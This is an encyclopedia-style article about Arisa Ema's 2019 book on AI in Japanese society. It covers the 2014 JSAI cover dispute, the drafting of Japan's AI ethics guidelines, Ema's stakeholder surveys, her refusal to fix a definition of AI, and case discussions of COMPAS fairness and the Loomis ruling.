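# Arisa Ema's "AI社会の歩き方" (A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society, 2019)

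## The book, its author and the events it records

*AI社会の歩き方* (*AI shakai no arukikata*) is a Japanese book about artificial intelligence and the people who talk about it. Its author, Arisa Ema, is a researcher at the University of Tokyo who studies how technology and society affect each other. Kagaku Dojin published the book on 20 February 2019, at 272 pages in the small B6 format. Ema (2019), in her English summary of *AI shakai no arukikata*, translates the title as *A traveler's guide to the AI society: How should we deal with AI?*

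*A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society* takes the reader through the groups that were discussing AI in Japan in the late 2010s: engineers, officials, companies, and scholars of law and philosophy. These groups often had different things in mind when they talked about AI, and Ema doesn't settle on a definition of her own. She had been moving among them since 2014, when a quarrel over a magazine cover brought her into contact with Japan's AI researchers. By the time the book came out, she had served on the researchers' ethics committee and on several government bodies that wrote principles for AI.

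### Ema and her field

Ema's field is STS, short for both "Science and Technology Studies" and "Science, Technology and Society". The first is an academic subject whose researchers point out problems that arise between science, technology and society. The second is closer to an activity, in which the same people look for ways of dealing with those problems. *AIと社会* ("AI and Society"), Ema's slides for a lecture in November 2022, put the sociology, philosophy, anthropology and history of science under the first heading, and science policy and science communication under the second. Her examples of the problems were genetically modified food, nanotechnology, cloning and nuclear power. She also told her audience that STS researchers are not "scary people", presumably because scientists can be wary of someone whose job is to study them.

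Ema studied surveillance before she turned to AI. In 2007 she won a University of Tokyo prize for a student paper on a system that used radio tags to watch over children. Her 2012 doctoral thesis was about public attitudes to surveillance technology. She then spent three years at Kyoto University and returned to Tokyo in April 2015.

Ema, who does not build AI systems, compares her work to a general practitioner's in the University of Tokyo's profile *A "general health practitioner" of AI and society* (2020), which describes her as of September 2019. She refers people with questions about AI and society to the right specialist in technology, law, policy or business. She also brings these specialists together, work that began with the cover.

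### The maid on the cover

In January 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's main academic society for AI, renamed its journal from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* and gave it a new cover. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications introduced the change in the issue's preface. In *Announcement on name change and new cover design*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) wrote that the new look might have surprised many readers.

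For decades, the cover of JSAI's journal had carried dense text and diagrams. The new cover was a drawing of a young woman with a sweeping brush in one hand, a book in the other and a thick cable running into her back, as AFP reported in *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014). JSAI had picked the design from about 100 competition entries, hoping to make the specialist journal more appealing. It sold 3,000 to 3,500 copies an issue.

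The public argument had begun in December 2013, before the issue's cover date. Many people called the picture sexist. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023), a history of the country's AI principles, cites the scholar Jennifer Robertson, who read the drawing as equating women with housework and the book in the maid's hand as implying that reading distracts working women from their chores. Critics on social media also faulted the people who had chosen the drawing, saying that the society's members and leaders were overwhelmingly men and that nobody there had noticed a problem.

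JSAI apologised on 9 January in a statement under the names of the journal's chief editor and deputy. The editors denied any intention to discriminate against women but conceded that the design left "room for the interpretation that women should clean". They regretted that a public academic body had not considered the matter more carefully, and pointed out that AI has no physical form and is hard to draw.

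The journal then ran a special feature on the dispute in its March 2014 issue. It included Ikeda and Yamasak (2014), *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*, in which two scholars from outside the field wrote from the viewpoint of visual representation studies. A year after the maid appeared, the journal changed its cover again, and Osawa (2015), *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*, summarised the opinions it had received. Hirotaka Osawa, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, was by then working with Ema. Her publication list at Tokyo College, the University of Tokyo institute where she now holds her post, includes a 2015 conference paper on the cover that she wrote with him and two others.

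### A study group and an ethics committee

Ema had been studying the social effects of information technology for years when the dispute made her notice that she had no place to talk with the researchers developing it, she said in a round-table interview of about 2017, *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). So in 2014 she and some colleagues started one, called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR). Wright names Hiromitsu Hattori, of the information science college at Ritsumeikan University, as her co-founder.

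According to Ema, AIR first spent a year building trust between people from "completely different cultures", and she thought that discussion would almost certainly have failed without it. The group had no leader, and whoever came up with an interesting idea formed a team to pursue it. Members visited a robot hotel and farms that had introduced information technology, to see what the technology changed there. They also recorded an oral history of the 1980s, when Japan had an earlier AI boom.

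Ema then led a publicly funded project under the group's name. JST's outline of the project, *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility*, starts from the observation that people with different values form silos, and that conflicts and "flame-wars" break out when the silos meet. This fairly describes what had happened to JSAI. The project's sixteen investigators came from informatics, engineering, medicine, political science, stem-cell ethics and a department of animation culture. They wanted a platform free of the biases that business and policy bring, an aim slightly at odds with the committee seats Ema was taking in the same years.

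JSAI set up an ethics committee, also in 2014. Wright says that Ema, as a member of the society, successfully lobbied for it during the backlash, and cites a 2018 conference talk by Ema and an article from the committee. In *Advancing AI Ethics in Japan*, a 2020 interview with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, Ema says only that the committee came after the controversy. The claim that she lobbied for it therefore rests mainly on Wright, though the dates are consistent with it. Her curriculum vitae lists her as a member from 2015, the year after the committee was set up.

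The committee's membership was unusual for a learned society. JSAI's slides *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?", 2016) list nine members. Most were university AI researchers, but it also included a science fiction writer, a science writer and a man from a business consultancy, as well as Ema. Matsuo, who had signed the preface to the maid issue, became the chair.

On those slides, the committee observed that nobody agreed on what AI was and that forecasts of its progress varied widely. It worried that, during the public AI boom, someone outside the field might at any moment issue a hasty "three laws of AI". The members wanted to keep the subject from becoming a political or marketing tool, and thought they needed a public voice of their own to do so. Events in the news made this more urgent. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), which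 Ema co-wrote, opens with the first fatal crash of a Tesla car in Florida, Microsoft's chatbot Tay praising Hitler, and frequent reports about AI taking people's jobs.

The committee released a draft code for researchers in early June 2016 and debated it in public at JSAI's annual meeting that month. It then took comments online, consulted ethics specialists and finished a revised version in December. The society's board approved it in 2017 as the JSAI Ethical Guidelines. In an accompanying statement, Matsuo (2017) called the guidelines a preliminary step towards dialogue between the society and the public.

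### From the society to the government

Officials had taken up the subject by then. Matsuo and colleagues date discussions at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications from 2015, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, set up an advisory board on AI and human society in May 2016. Ema joined both efforts before JSAI had finished its guidelines. She lists a seat on the ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society in 2016 and one on the Cabinet Office board in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 she joined the Cabinet Office council that drafted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The pool of experts was small, and Wright found many of the same people on several committees.

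The documents that came out of this work between 2017 and 2019 were:

- **February 2017:** the JSAI Ethical Guidelines, from the society's ethics committee.
- **2017:** the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions, from the ministry's conference.
- **2018:** the Draft AI Utilization Principles, from the same conference.
- **March 2019:** the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, from the Cabinet Office council. This is Wright's date; Ema gave February in her 2020 interview.
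- **2019:** the AI Utilization Guidelines, a revision of the 2018 draft.

None of them carries a legal penalty. The ministry's conference described its texts as "soft law", meaning guidance that people follow voluntarily.

Ema also had ties to industry. In 2017 and 2018 she co-chaired the Japanese committee of an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and in 2018 she joined the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association. When the book appeared, she belonged to an academic society's ethics committee, an industry association's board and a government council, all of which dealt with its subject.

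### How the book is laid out

Chapter 1 is about AI technology and the difficulties engineers have with it. Ema sorts AI research into types, such as systems that follow rules and systems that learn from data, and includes a category for "technology yet to be seen", her phrase for AI that did not exist when she wrote. Chapter 2 covers science policy and the values that AI affects, with sections on innovation, ethics and governance. Chapter 3 deals with the use of AI in business and at work, and also discusses people who do not use it. Chapter 4 covers rights, law, philosophy, autonomous weapons and the merging of people with machines. In chapter 5, Ema writes about herself and others who, like her, act as a "boundary-spanner" between groups.

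Each chapter has three sections, and a short story runs through the whole book in sixteen episodes, one at the start and one after each of the fifteen sections. The story follows a group travelling through the communities that the chapters describe. Its episodes have titles like "At the capital", "To the West" and "Rabbit shop", and the last is called "End of the Beginning". Ema says she included the story because the communities are connected, and giving each its own chapter could easily make them look separate.

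The book also has six short columns. One is about the "winter" in which AI research fell out of favour. Others cover a workshop on splitting jobs into tasks, a symposium on AI and inclusion in Brazil, and a project on dystopias.

In the afterword Ema offers another name for the book, "AI community infiltration record: 2014-2018". The years run from the cover dispute to her seat on the Cabinet Office council. "Infiltration" is partly a joke, but it also accurately describes the work of an STS researcher who takes both halves of the field seriously. To study AI researchers she had to join their community, and once inside she helped run their committees and write their guidelines. In her summary Ema says that she both "studies" and "bridges" the AI community, and that she became deeply involved in its academic societies, its industry associations and the policies around it.

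Ema writes about her own position because she holds that researchers work within particular values and a particular common sense, and need to be aware of this. In the 2017 interview she called this "reflexiveness" and described it as constantly checking one's own standpoint, values and expertise as circumstances change. In Chapter 5 she applies it to herself, setting out her position "as objectively as possible". This is useful to readers because her writing on Japanese AI policy is partly about committees she sat on. She knows things about them that an outsider wouldn't, but she also has a stake in how they look. Readers can take that stake into account once she has declared it, though she still has it.

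## Why Ema leaves AI undefined and asks for dialogue

Ema says in the introduction to *A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society* that she won't give AI a single definition, and her case for dialogue starts from that decision.

In her English summary of the book, Ema writes that AI is now used in medicine, agriculture, finance and services. Deciding how to use it takes knowledge from engineers, officials, companies, non-profit organisations and scholars of the humanities and social sciences. These groups all use the word "AI", though each means something slightly different by it, and everyone can talk about it "in their own words". STS scholars call this kind of thing a "boundary object", because people who disagree about what it is can still work on it together.

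She then argues that "talking about AI is talking about societies". The utopias people expect and the dystopias they fear show what they and their communities want. Someone who hopes for a robot to look after an ageing parent, for instance, probably also has a view on how much of that work families should do. A group that began by fixing a definition would decide which machines to discuss before it knew what its members hoped for or feared. Ema therefore recommends clarifying each group's expectations and difficulties first, and avoiding detailed arguments about definitions. She also wants people and communities to connect the groups, since groups seldom clarify these things by themselves.

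Some questions about AI aren't about society in this way. Whether a program misses small tumours, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's hopes. But on her page at Tokyo College, Ema gives a reason for dialogue that applies to technical work too. Information technology takes in the biases of its designers and their society, often without anyone noticing, and so reproduces existing power relations. Designers would struggle to find these biases alone. This argument doesn't depend on the word "AI" being vague, and it is probably the better of the two.

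AI researchers themselves have complained about the vagueness. Satoshi Kurihara (栗原), in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The truth about the AI threat and the coexistence of people and AI"), blames the term "AI" for the current confusion. Kurihara, who had co-signed the preface to the maid issue, lists worries as different as biased training data, lost jobs, the re-creation of a dead singer and autonomous weapons. He responds by separating AI that serves as a tool from AI that acts autonomously, which is a step towards defining AI.

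### Three ranges of AI

Ema makes a similar division. Her 2019 book includes the phrase "technology yet to be seen", but she explains the division most fully in her Finance Ministry lecture of November 2022, where she described three ranges that the word "AI" can cover and the worries specific to each.

Some people use "AI" to mean an extension of current information technology, such as programs that follow rules. Existing guidelines deal with most of the worries about this kind of AI: privacy, security, unequal access, and whether developers can control and explain what they have made.

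Others mean systems that learn from data and do part of the work of human thinking, such as recognising, reasoning or deciding. They worry that a biased system will affect jobs and human rights. They also worry that nobody can see how such a system reached its result, which makes fairness and accountability harder to secure than with older technology.

"Technology yet to be seen" covers machines with autonomy, a self or consciousness. People who have these in mind warn of dangers such as lethal autonomous weapons.

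The ranges can produce a quarrel. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a tool that helps doctors diagnose lung disease from X-rays, and holds a meeting on whether to "use AI". The head of IT pictures another program on the network and asks who will have access to the images. A radiologist knows that the tool learned from old X-rays and asks whether those patients resembled the hospital's own. A patients' representative imagines a machine that will diagnose people without a doctor. The head of IT is in favour, the representative is against, and the radiologist thinks it depends. They could argue for an hour before noticing that each is picturing a different machine.

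If someone first asks each of them what they expect and fear, part of the quarrel goes away. The representative learns that a doctor will sign every diagnosis, and the head of IT learns that a security check won't show whether the tool works badly on older women. The representative may still object that a doctor who signs forty diagnoses an hour isn't checking much. Sorting out the ranges doesn't resolve that objection, but all three are now talking about the same tool.

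### The person in the middle

Ema calls someone who runs such a meeting well a "boundary-spanner". Chapter 5 also has a heading on "insider outsiders", which fits how she described her own position in the University of Tokyo's profile, where she hoped to keep moving "between outsider and insider, and between observer and performer". An insider hears what a group's members say in private but may stop noticing what the group takes for granted, which an outsider still notices. The role also gives a person some power, because whoever carries ideas between two groups chooses which ones to pass on, and neither group can easily check how accurately they were conveyed.

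Another heading in the chapter describes people who create a community where members can "set fire with peace of mind". This is presumably a play on *enjō*, "going up in flames", the Japanese term for an online pile-on like the one over the maid cover. AIR spent its first year building trust for much the same purpose.

Chapter 5 also lists the mismatches that a boundary-spanner has to deal with. One is that disciplines use the same word for different concepts. "Autonomy", for example, appears in Ema's 2022 lecture both as a property of machines that don't exist yet and as something that people may lose to machines.

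Another is between "needs and seeds". "Seeds" is Japanese business English for technologies that a laboratory has and wants to find a use for. For example, a hospital may need less paperwork, while a laboratory has a program that reads X-rays.

Ema also lists differences in expertise, values and context, and the way people talk about "risk". In her 2022 lecture, she split risk into four kinds. For risks to life, she named insurance schemes and the question of who is responsible. Risks to dignity include systems that steer people's choices, and raise the question of what privacy means. Law can deal with risks to money. Risks to autonomy range from employment to the survival of humanity. Two people who agree that AI is "risky" may therefore want different things, one an insurance scheme and the other a ban on a weapon.

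### The stakeholder survey

Ema had measured some of these differences before she wrote the book. In *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ema, Akiya and colleagues looked for gaps between stakeholders' views so that people designing the technology could take them into account. They included science fiction writers because many AI researchers have said that fiction influenced their work.

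The first round ran for a week in December 2015. Ema and her colleagues recruited specialists through academic mailing lists, a science fiction writers' club, Facebook groups and leaflets, and 822 people answered. They dropped 21 whose field they couldn't determine. A survey company supplied 500 members of the public, and 500 more people from particular professions in February 2016. Ema's paper for the 2016 conference of JSAI gives the size of each group:

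| Round | Group | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | AI researchers | 110 |
| | Researchers in the humanities and social sciences | 112 |
| | Policy and research-funding staff | 79 |
| | Science fiction writers and others in creative or editorial work | 45 |
| | Other researchers in science, engineering and medicine | 455 |
| | General public | 500 |
| February 2016 | AI researchers at companies | 150 |
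| | Lawyers and company legal staff | 150 |
| | Civil servants and think-tank staff | 100 |
| | Media workers | 50 |
| | People in religious work | 50 |

The respondents said how people and machines should divide the work over the next ten years in eight activities: driving, childcare, elder care, life decisions such as marriage or a career, health management, creative work, disaster prevention and military activity. For each activity, they could choose to leave it to people alone, let people lead with machines as tools, let machines lead under human supervision, or leave it almost entirely to machines, or they could answer "don't know".

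The groups disagreed most about driving. About 10% of the public would leave it almost entirely to machines, compared with about 40% of AI researchers and of people in creative work. Across the eight activities, the public chose "people alone" more often than any other group, and the creative group was even more willing than the AI researchers to hand activities over to machines. The remaining groups fell in between, and Ema suggested that they could act as a bridge between AI researchers and the public.

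Respondents' views also differed by activity. A companion paper, *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention* (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016), reported that respondents were more favourable to AI in driving, disaster prevention and military activity, which depend on social consensus. For personal matters such as life events, they tended to want people in charge and AI as a tool.

The reasons respondents gave support Ema's argument better than the percentages do. Many who preferred machines said that machines make fewer mistakes or are more reliable. Some who preferred humans alone picked the same reasons, because they thought humans make fewer mistakes. A count of votes for and against machines would not have shown that both sides wanted reliability.

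The survey is a weak measure of what each profession thinks. The specialists chose whether to answer, and only 64 of the roughly 4,300 people on JSAI's mailing list did. Men made up 88% of the AI researchers but half of the public sample, and 90% of the AI researchers had been to graduate school, compared with 6% of the public sample. Differences in gender or education may therefore explain some of the gap between AI researchers and the public. Ema and her colleagues called the study preliminary.

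Other findings were discouraging for anyone who hopes for dialogue. The AI researchers tended to think that experts should decide the direction of research, and were rather reluctant to share their expertise with other communities. The public was the group least interested in helping to assess the technology's effects. These two groups also differed widely in their views on driving.

JST repeated the questions with 500 members of the public each December until 2018. One question was about when society should start to consider the ethical, legal and social effects of intelligent machines. The share answering "don't know" rose every year, from 17% in 2015 to 24% in 2018, while the share choosing the trial stage, just before a technology enters society, fell from 41% to 33%. Japan's committees were writing AI principles in those years, but the figures give no sign that the experts' discussions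 had made the wider public surer. The figures can't show that the kind of dialogue Ema recommends fails, because most respondents had probably never taken part in it.

### Rules need definitions

An open definition brings people into a discussion, but lawmakers have to specify whom and what a law covers. Suppose a government required hospitals to register their AI. If "AI" included every extension of existing information technology, they would have to register their appointment software. If it meant only systems that learn from data, they could leave a rule-following diagnosis program unregistered, though its mistakes could hurt patients just as badly. If it meant only "technology yet to be seen", they would have nothing to register. An inspector can't leave the question open as Ema does, and a hospital facing a fine would use the vagueness to argue for the narrowest reading and avoid registering.

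Ema faced a version of this problem in her own survey on relations between people and machines. She and her colleagues wrote that a definition of AI is "critical" for such a questionnaire. Earlier surveys had defined AI as a machine that matches human abilities. In her JSAI conference paper, Ema objected that this definition leads to questions about when machines will replace people, as if society did not influence how technology develops. She wanted to know how people and machines would share the work. The questionnaire therefore avoided the word "AI" and asked about "intelligent machines and systems", which it described as services that sense a person's condition or wishes and act on them in advance. Its examples included medical diagnosis by machine, self-driving cars and phone apps that manage a schedule or give advice.

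Ema also defines AI when she teaches. In the 2022 lecture, and again in keynote slides posted in February 2025, she described it as technology that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then classify or predict from new data. This definition leaves out rule-following programs, which she had included as one range of AI in the 2022 lecture. The inconsistency is mild, since an audience needs a starting point. It suggests that she rejects a single definition for every purpose but is willing to define AI for a particular task.

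Talking first, and then defining only what a particular rule needs, is also the best reply her work offers to the objection. Many of the tools in her 2022 lecture would work this way. Ema listed risk assessment for companies; standards, audits and insurance for industry associations; and laws, accident investigations and whistleblower protection for public bodies. Someone investigating a missed diagnosis needs to know what the X-ray tool did and who relied on it, but doesn't need a general theory of AI. In 2020 Ema and two co-authors proposed a way to classify medical AI systems by type, which is a narrower definition of this kind.

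In February 2026 Ema offered a classification that a lawmaker might find more useful than the three ranges. In slides for a working group on Japan's school curriculum, Ema sorted AI by its relationship to people:

- **Support:** AI does part of a mental task, and a person makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. The problems include growing inequality.
- **Environment:** AI manages the places where people live and work, and a person sometimes evaluates the result. The danger is a surveillance society.
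- **Extension:** AI merges with a person's body or mind, as in a powered suit, and the person chooses whether to accept this. People may come to depend on it.
- **Companion:** people trust AI as an "other", for example as an adviser, a romantic partner or a colleague. Dependence is the danger here too.

A law can assign a duty to the person who makes the final decision, however the software works. Ema added that these relationships aren't fixed. If the hospital's doctors stop checking the X-ray tool's results, the tool is no longer just supporting them, even though its code hasn't changed. She proposed that schools teach AI literacy as the ability to design such relationships. Primary pupils would learn to notice them, and high-school students would learn to judge and design them.

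The reply leaves a gap, because someone still has to choose the categories, and that choice affects whose fears are counted. Ema and her colleagues described intelligent machines through everyday services, which made their questions answerable but left out conscious machines. A respondent who worried mainly about those had little chance to say so. A survey loses some information through such an omission, but a law could leave people without protection. Lawmakers can learn through dialogue beforehand who would lose from a given definition, but they still have to pick one, and Ema's argument doesn't include a way to choose.

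## What the book says about ethics, responsibility, work and risk

The word "ethics" can cause the same confusion as "AI". In chapter 2, Ema separates three subjects that people may mean by "AI and ethics": the ethics of researchers, the ethics of AI, and AI that behaves ethically. She had explained this division in May 2017, at a public discussion JSAI held on its new guidelines.

The ethics of researchers covers scientific misconduct and a scientist's responsibility to society, and is much the same for chemists and AI researchers. The ethics of AI covers both the principles and governance that guide how people develop AI and AI's effects on society, the law and the economy. Ethical AI means machines that act morally. Ema compared this division to neuroethics, which includes both the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics.

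The division helps in deciding whom to invite. A learned society can write rules against faked results mostly by itself, but it needs other people's help to work out how AI will affect employment. When Ema sorted recent documents by subject, she put the JSAI guidelines mostly under the ethics of researchers. A Cabinet Office report covered AI's effects on society, in response to public anxiety. Documents from the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, covered the ethics of AI and touched on ethical AI.

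### The nine guidelines

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) has nine articles. Under the first three, the society's members promise to work for the good of humanity, obey the law and respect privacy. In the fourth, they acknowledge that AI may create new inequality and discrimination. They also promise to keep AI safe and under control, and to explain its limits truthfully. Under the seventh article, probably the most demanding, members must check the effects of what they have built and warn all of society of any danger they find, and nobody who reports misuse should suffer for it. The eighth commits them to learning from the different views of AI in society.

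Matsuo described the guidelines as "expressing what is obvious", and the committee had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against them. It wanted to show the public that AI researchers were not "mad scientists".

The ninth article requires AI to follow the same guidelines as JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". This is the only article about ethical AI, and Matsuo said the technology it concerns did not exist yet. He hoped the article would make people discuss what being a member of society means.

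At the May 2017 meeting, Danit Gal of the IEEE's ethics initiative pointed out that people do not fully understand human intelligence, yet build AI in their own image and expect it to be as accountable as they are. She also asked whether an AI "member" would have rights and obligations. According to JSAI, one panellist thought AI would need legal personhood, and the panel said an AI partner would deserve freedom of expression. Matsuo answered that Japanese culture tends to treat AI as a partner, and mentioned the cartoon robot Astro Boy. A later poll suggests this tendency has limits. In Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026), 65.1% of respondents in Japan did not think AI would replace their friends and families, and 24.9% thought it would.

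The ninth article also leaves open who is responsible when an AI breaks the rules. A program has no reputation or job to lose, unlike a researcher who hides a danger.

### From what to how

Chapter 2 then moves from what the principles should be to how to apply them, with sections on academic toolkits, industry best practices, governance and Japan's own difficulties. The question of how to apply them became more pressing because the lists of principles had largely converged by 2022. In a lecture that year, Ema compared two overviews of the world's AI principles, one from Harvard and one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both included fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, security and accountability, though only the Chinese one included artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

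Ema illustrates how to apply principles with the example of a company that wants face recognition at the entrance to its building. The company starts from its own values and principles, then lists what could go wrong, such as biased data or interference with the image, and traces how one cause leads to another. Finally, it chooses controls, which may include changing the data, setting rules for use, or training staff, for example so that a guard knows when to overrule a biased camera.

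### Who gets the wrong score

Fairness is on every list, but people can still disagree about whether a particular system is fair. In a quiz during the 2022 lecture, Ema asked her audience whether it was constitutional for American courts to use a system that predicts reoffending.

The system is Northpointe's COMPAS, which scores people from 1 to 10. In Ema's figures, its errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 23.5% of white defendants and 44.9% of Black defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants as low risk.

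These figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a news organisation's study of people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica counted both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its raw counts also show what happened to every 100 defendants in each group:

| Outcome and rating | White, per 100 | Black, per 100 |
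|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 46 | 27 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 14 | 22 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 19 | 14 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 21 | 37 |

ProPublica thought COMPAS was unfair because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend. The table supports this too. Of the 59 Black defendants with such a rating, 37 reoffended, as did 21 of the 35 white defendants, or about 60% of each group.

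Both sides could be right because they were measuring different things. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool generally can't satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders the tool rates high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it rates low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the tool never gives a wrong high-risk rating.

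A tool can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly rate a larger share of the people who do not reoffend in one group as high risk. In ProPublica's data, 51 of every 100 Black defendants and 39 of every 100 white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool correctly rates two-thirds of the reoffenders in each group as high risk, which is 34 Black and 26 white defendants, and two-thirds of its high-risk ratings in each group are right. It then also wrongly rates 17 Black and 13 white defendants as high risk. Those are 35% of the 49 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 21% of the 61 white defendants who did not.

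*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in ProPublica's data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it has little effect on the rates of wrong ratings that Ema showed, so the criticism of COMPAS still holds.

In her lecture, Ema also distinguished several meanings of fairness. Individual fairness means treating people alike whatever group they belong to. Group fairness may mean equal results, which would require COMPAS to give higher-risk ratings to the same share of each group, instead of 35% of one and 59% of the other. It may also mean an equal chance of a correct rating, though Ema warned that this can produce unequal results. In her 2025 slides, she concluded that society has to decide what counts as fair before engineers can build it in. This is a strong case for dialogue, because being able to prove that two kinds of fairness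 conflict gives a mathematician no special authority to choose between them.

Those slides misstate the position of the developer, Northpointe. Ema described it as equal accuracy among people rated low risk, but Northpointe's argument was about those rated high risk. In ProPublica's data, the low-risk ratings were right for 71% of white and 65% of Black defendants, a wider gap than for the high-risk ratings.

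### The court's conditions

The answer to the quiz was that courts could keep using the system. Ema gave two conditions: a person must make the final decision, and users must be warned about possible racial bias.

The ruling she meant was the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described groups instead of him, and that it took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments but set detailed limits:

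- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- The score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision.
- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- The report containing the score must warn the judge about its weaknesses. These include the secret method, the possible racial bias and the lack of any study checking COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

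The court did not decide whether COMPAS discriminates by race, although Ema's 2025 slides present the case as a dispute about that. The Florida figures also did not show how well the system worked in Wisconsin.

It is also hard to verify that a person remains in charge. The sentencing judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted this, but nobody can check whether it is true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about it.

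### Someone to answer for harm

A better explanation of COMPAS would have helped those justices. In the 2022 lecture, Ema discussed "explainable AI", which can show, for example, which parts of an image most influenced a program's result. She thought this useful for engineers who repair systems and for specialists who need to find a cause, but said that people may sometimes be reassured more by knowing that someone will take responsibility and put things right than by an explanation.

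A patient whose X-ray has been read by a program may care less about seeing the suspicious area marked in red than about whether the hospital will take responsibility for a missed tumour. Responsibility is particularly hard to assign in Japan, where many AI companies sell to other companies. One firm may collect the data, another build the model and a third provide the service, so each can blame the others after an accident. Ema called for urgent discussion of what should happen in such cases.

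An investigator still needs an explanation to tell whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the way the hospital used it. Reassurance can also mislead, because a hospital might pay generous compensation while continuing to use a bad program.

### Tasks and jobs

The Wisconsin court let COMPAS do part of a judge's work and left the rest to the judge. Ema expects AI to change much other work in this way, and in Chapter 3 describes the change as a "creative rearrangement of tasks". Ema had already made this argument in *Tasks and Values* (2018), using two Japanese hotels as examples.

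At the Hen-na Hotel in Nagasaki Prefecture, robots worked at reception and cleaned the corridors. People looked after the robots and cleaned the bedrooms, because guests are sensitive about cleanliness there. The Kagaya, a luxury hotel in Ishikawa Prefecture, used machines only behind the scenes, where an automatic system carried meals so that staff could spend their time with guests. The two hotels had similar tasks to divide, but the Hen-na Hotel wanted higher productivity and the Kagaya wanted more attentive service. Ema therefore advised companies to decide what they value before buying a robot, and not to copy their competitors.

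She also called the fear that AI will take people's jobs "misplaced", which is too strong. By her own account, the Hen-na Hotel needed only about a third of the staff it would otherwise have had. If machines take over enough of three people's tasks, an employer may keep one person to do what remains. Looking at work task by task helps explain how jobs change, but not how many will be left.

Later evidence gives some support to the fear. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where AI tends to automate work rather than help people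 do it. The study can't prove that AI was the cause, but its findings fit a rearrangement in which experienced workers keep their jobs and employers need fewer beginners.

A column in the book covers Ema's task-separation workshop, where people try the rearranging themselves. According to her 2025 slides, participants introduce themselves by nickname, without their job titles, and write down what they have done since getting up. They also get prepared cards with tasks such as feeding a pet, choosing clothes, helping someone use the toilet, voting and passing sentence in court.

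The group then sorts the cards by whether they want a machine to do each task and whether a machine could probably do it within ten years. When people can't agree on a task, they split it into parts. Someone who enjoys cooking, for example, may refuse to hand over "meals" but gladly give up the washing-up. The aim is to put hopes and unease into words, and Ema asks participants not to criticise one another.

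The exercise would probably help a hotel's managers understand what cleaners want to keep, but it wouldn't oblige them to act on it. In the 2018 essay, Ema wrote that suffering at work would keep rising until each worker could say "no" to technology that felt invasive, but a workshop can't give workers that power.

### People who do not use AI

Some people refuse to use AI, and others are unable to. Chapter 3 opens with users and non-users, and chapter 4 returns to non-users in a section on basic rights. In the 2018 essay, Ema said that society should let people choose whether to use AI and prepare a safety net for those who don't. There are still many non-users. In Jiji Press's August 2026 poll, 30.8% of respondents said they used generative AI.

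A choice of this kind protects someone who would rather speak to a receptionist than a robot. It does less for someone like Loomis, because it was the judge who used COMPAS, and Loomis could not have kept the score out of his sentencing by declining to use AI himself. People in his position need a way to challenge the result.

### Technology yet to be seen

The book discusses general AI at the end of chapter 1, under the "dreams of researchers", together with the question of whether machines could compete with humans. It covers lethal autonomous weapons at the end of chapter 4, in a section titled "Prohibited, not considered as risk", alongside AI that improves human performance and the merging of people with machines.

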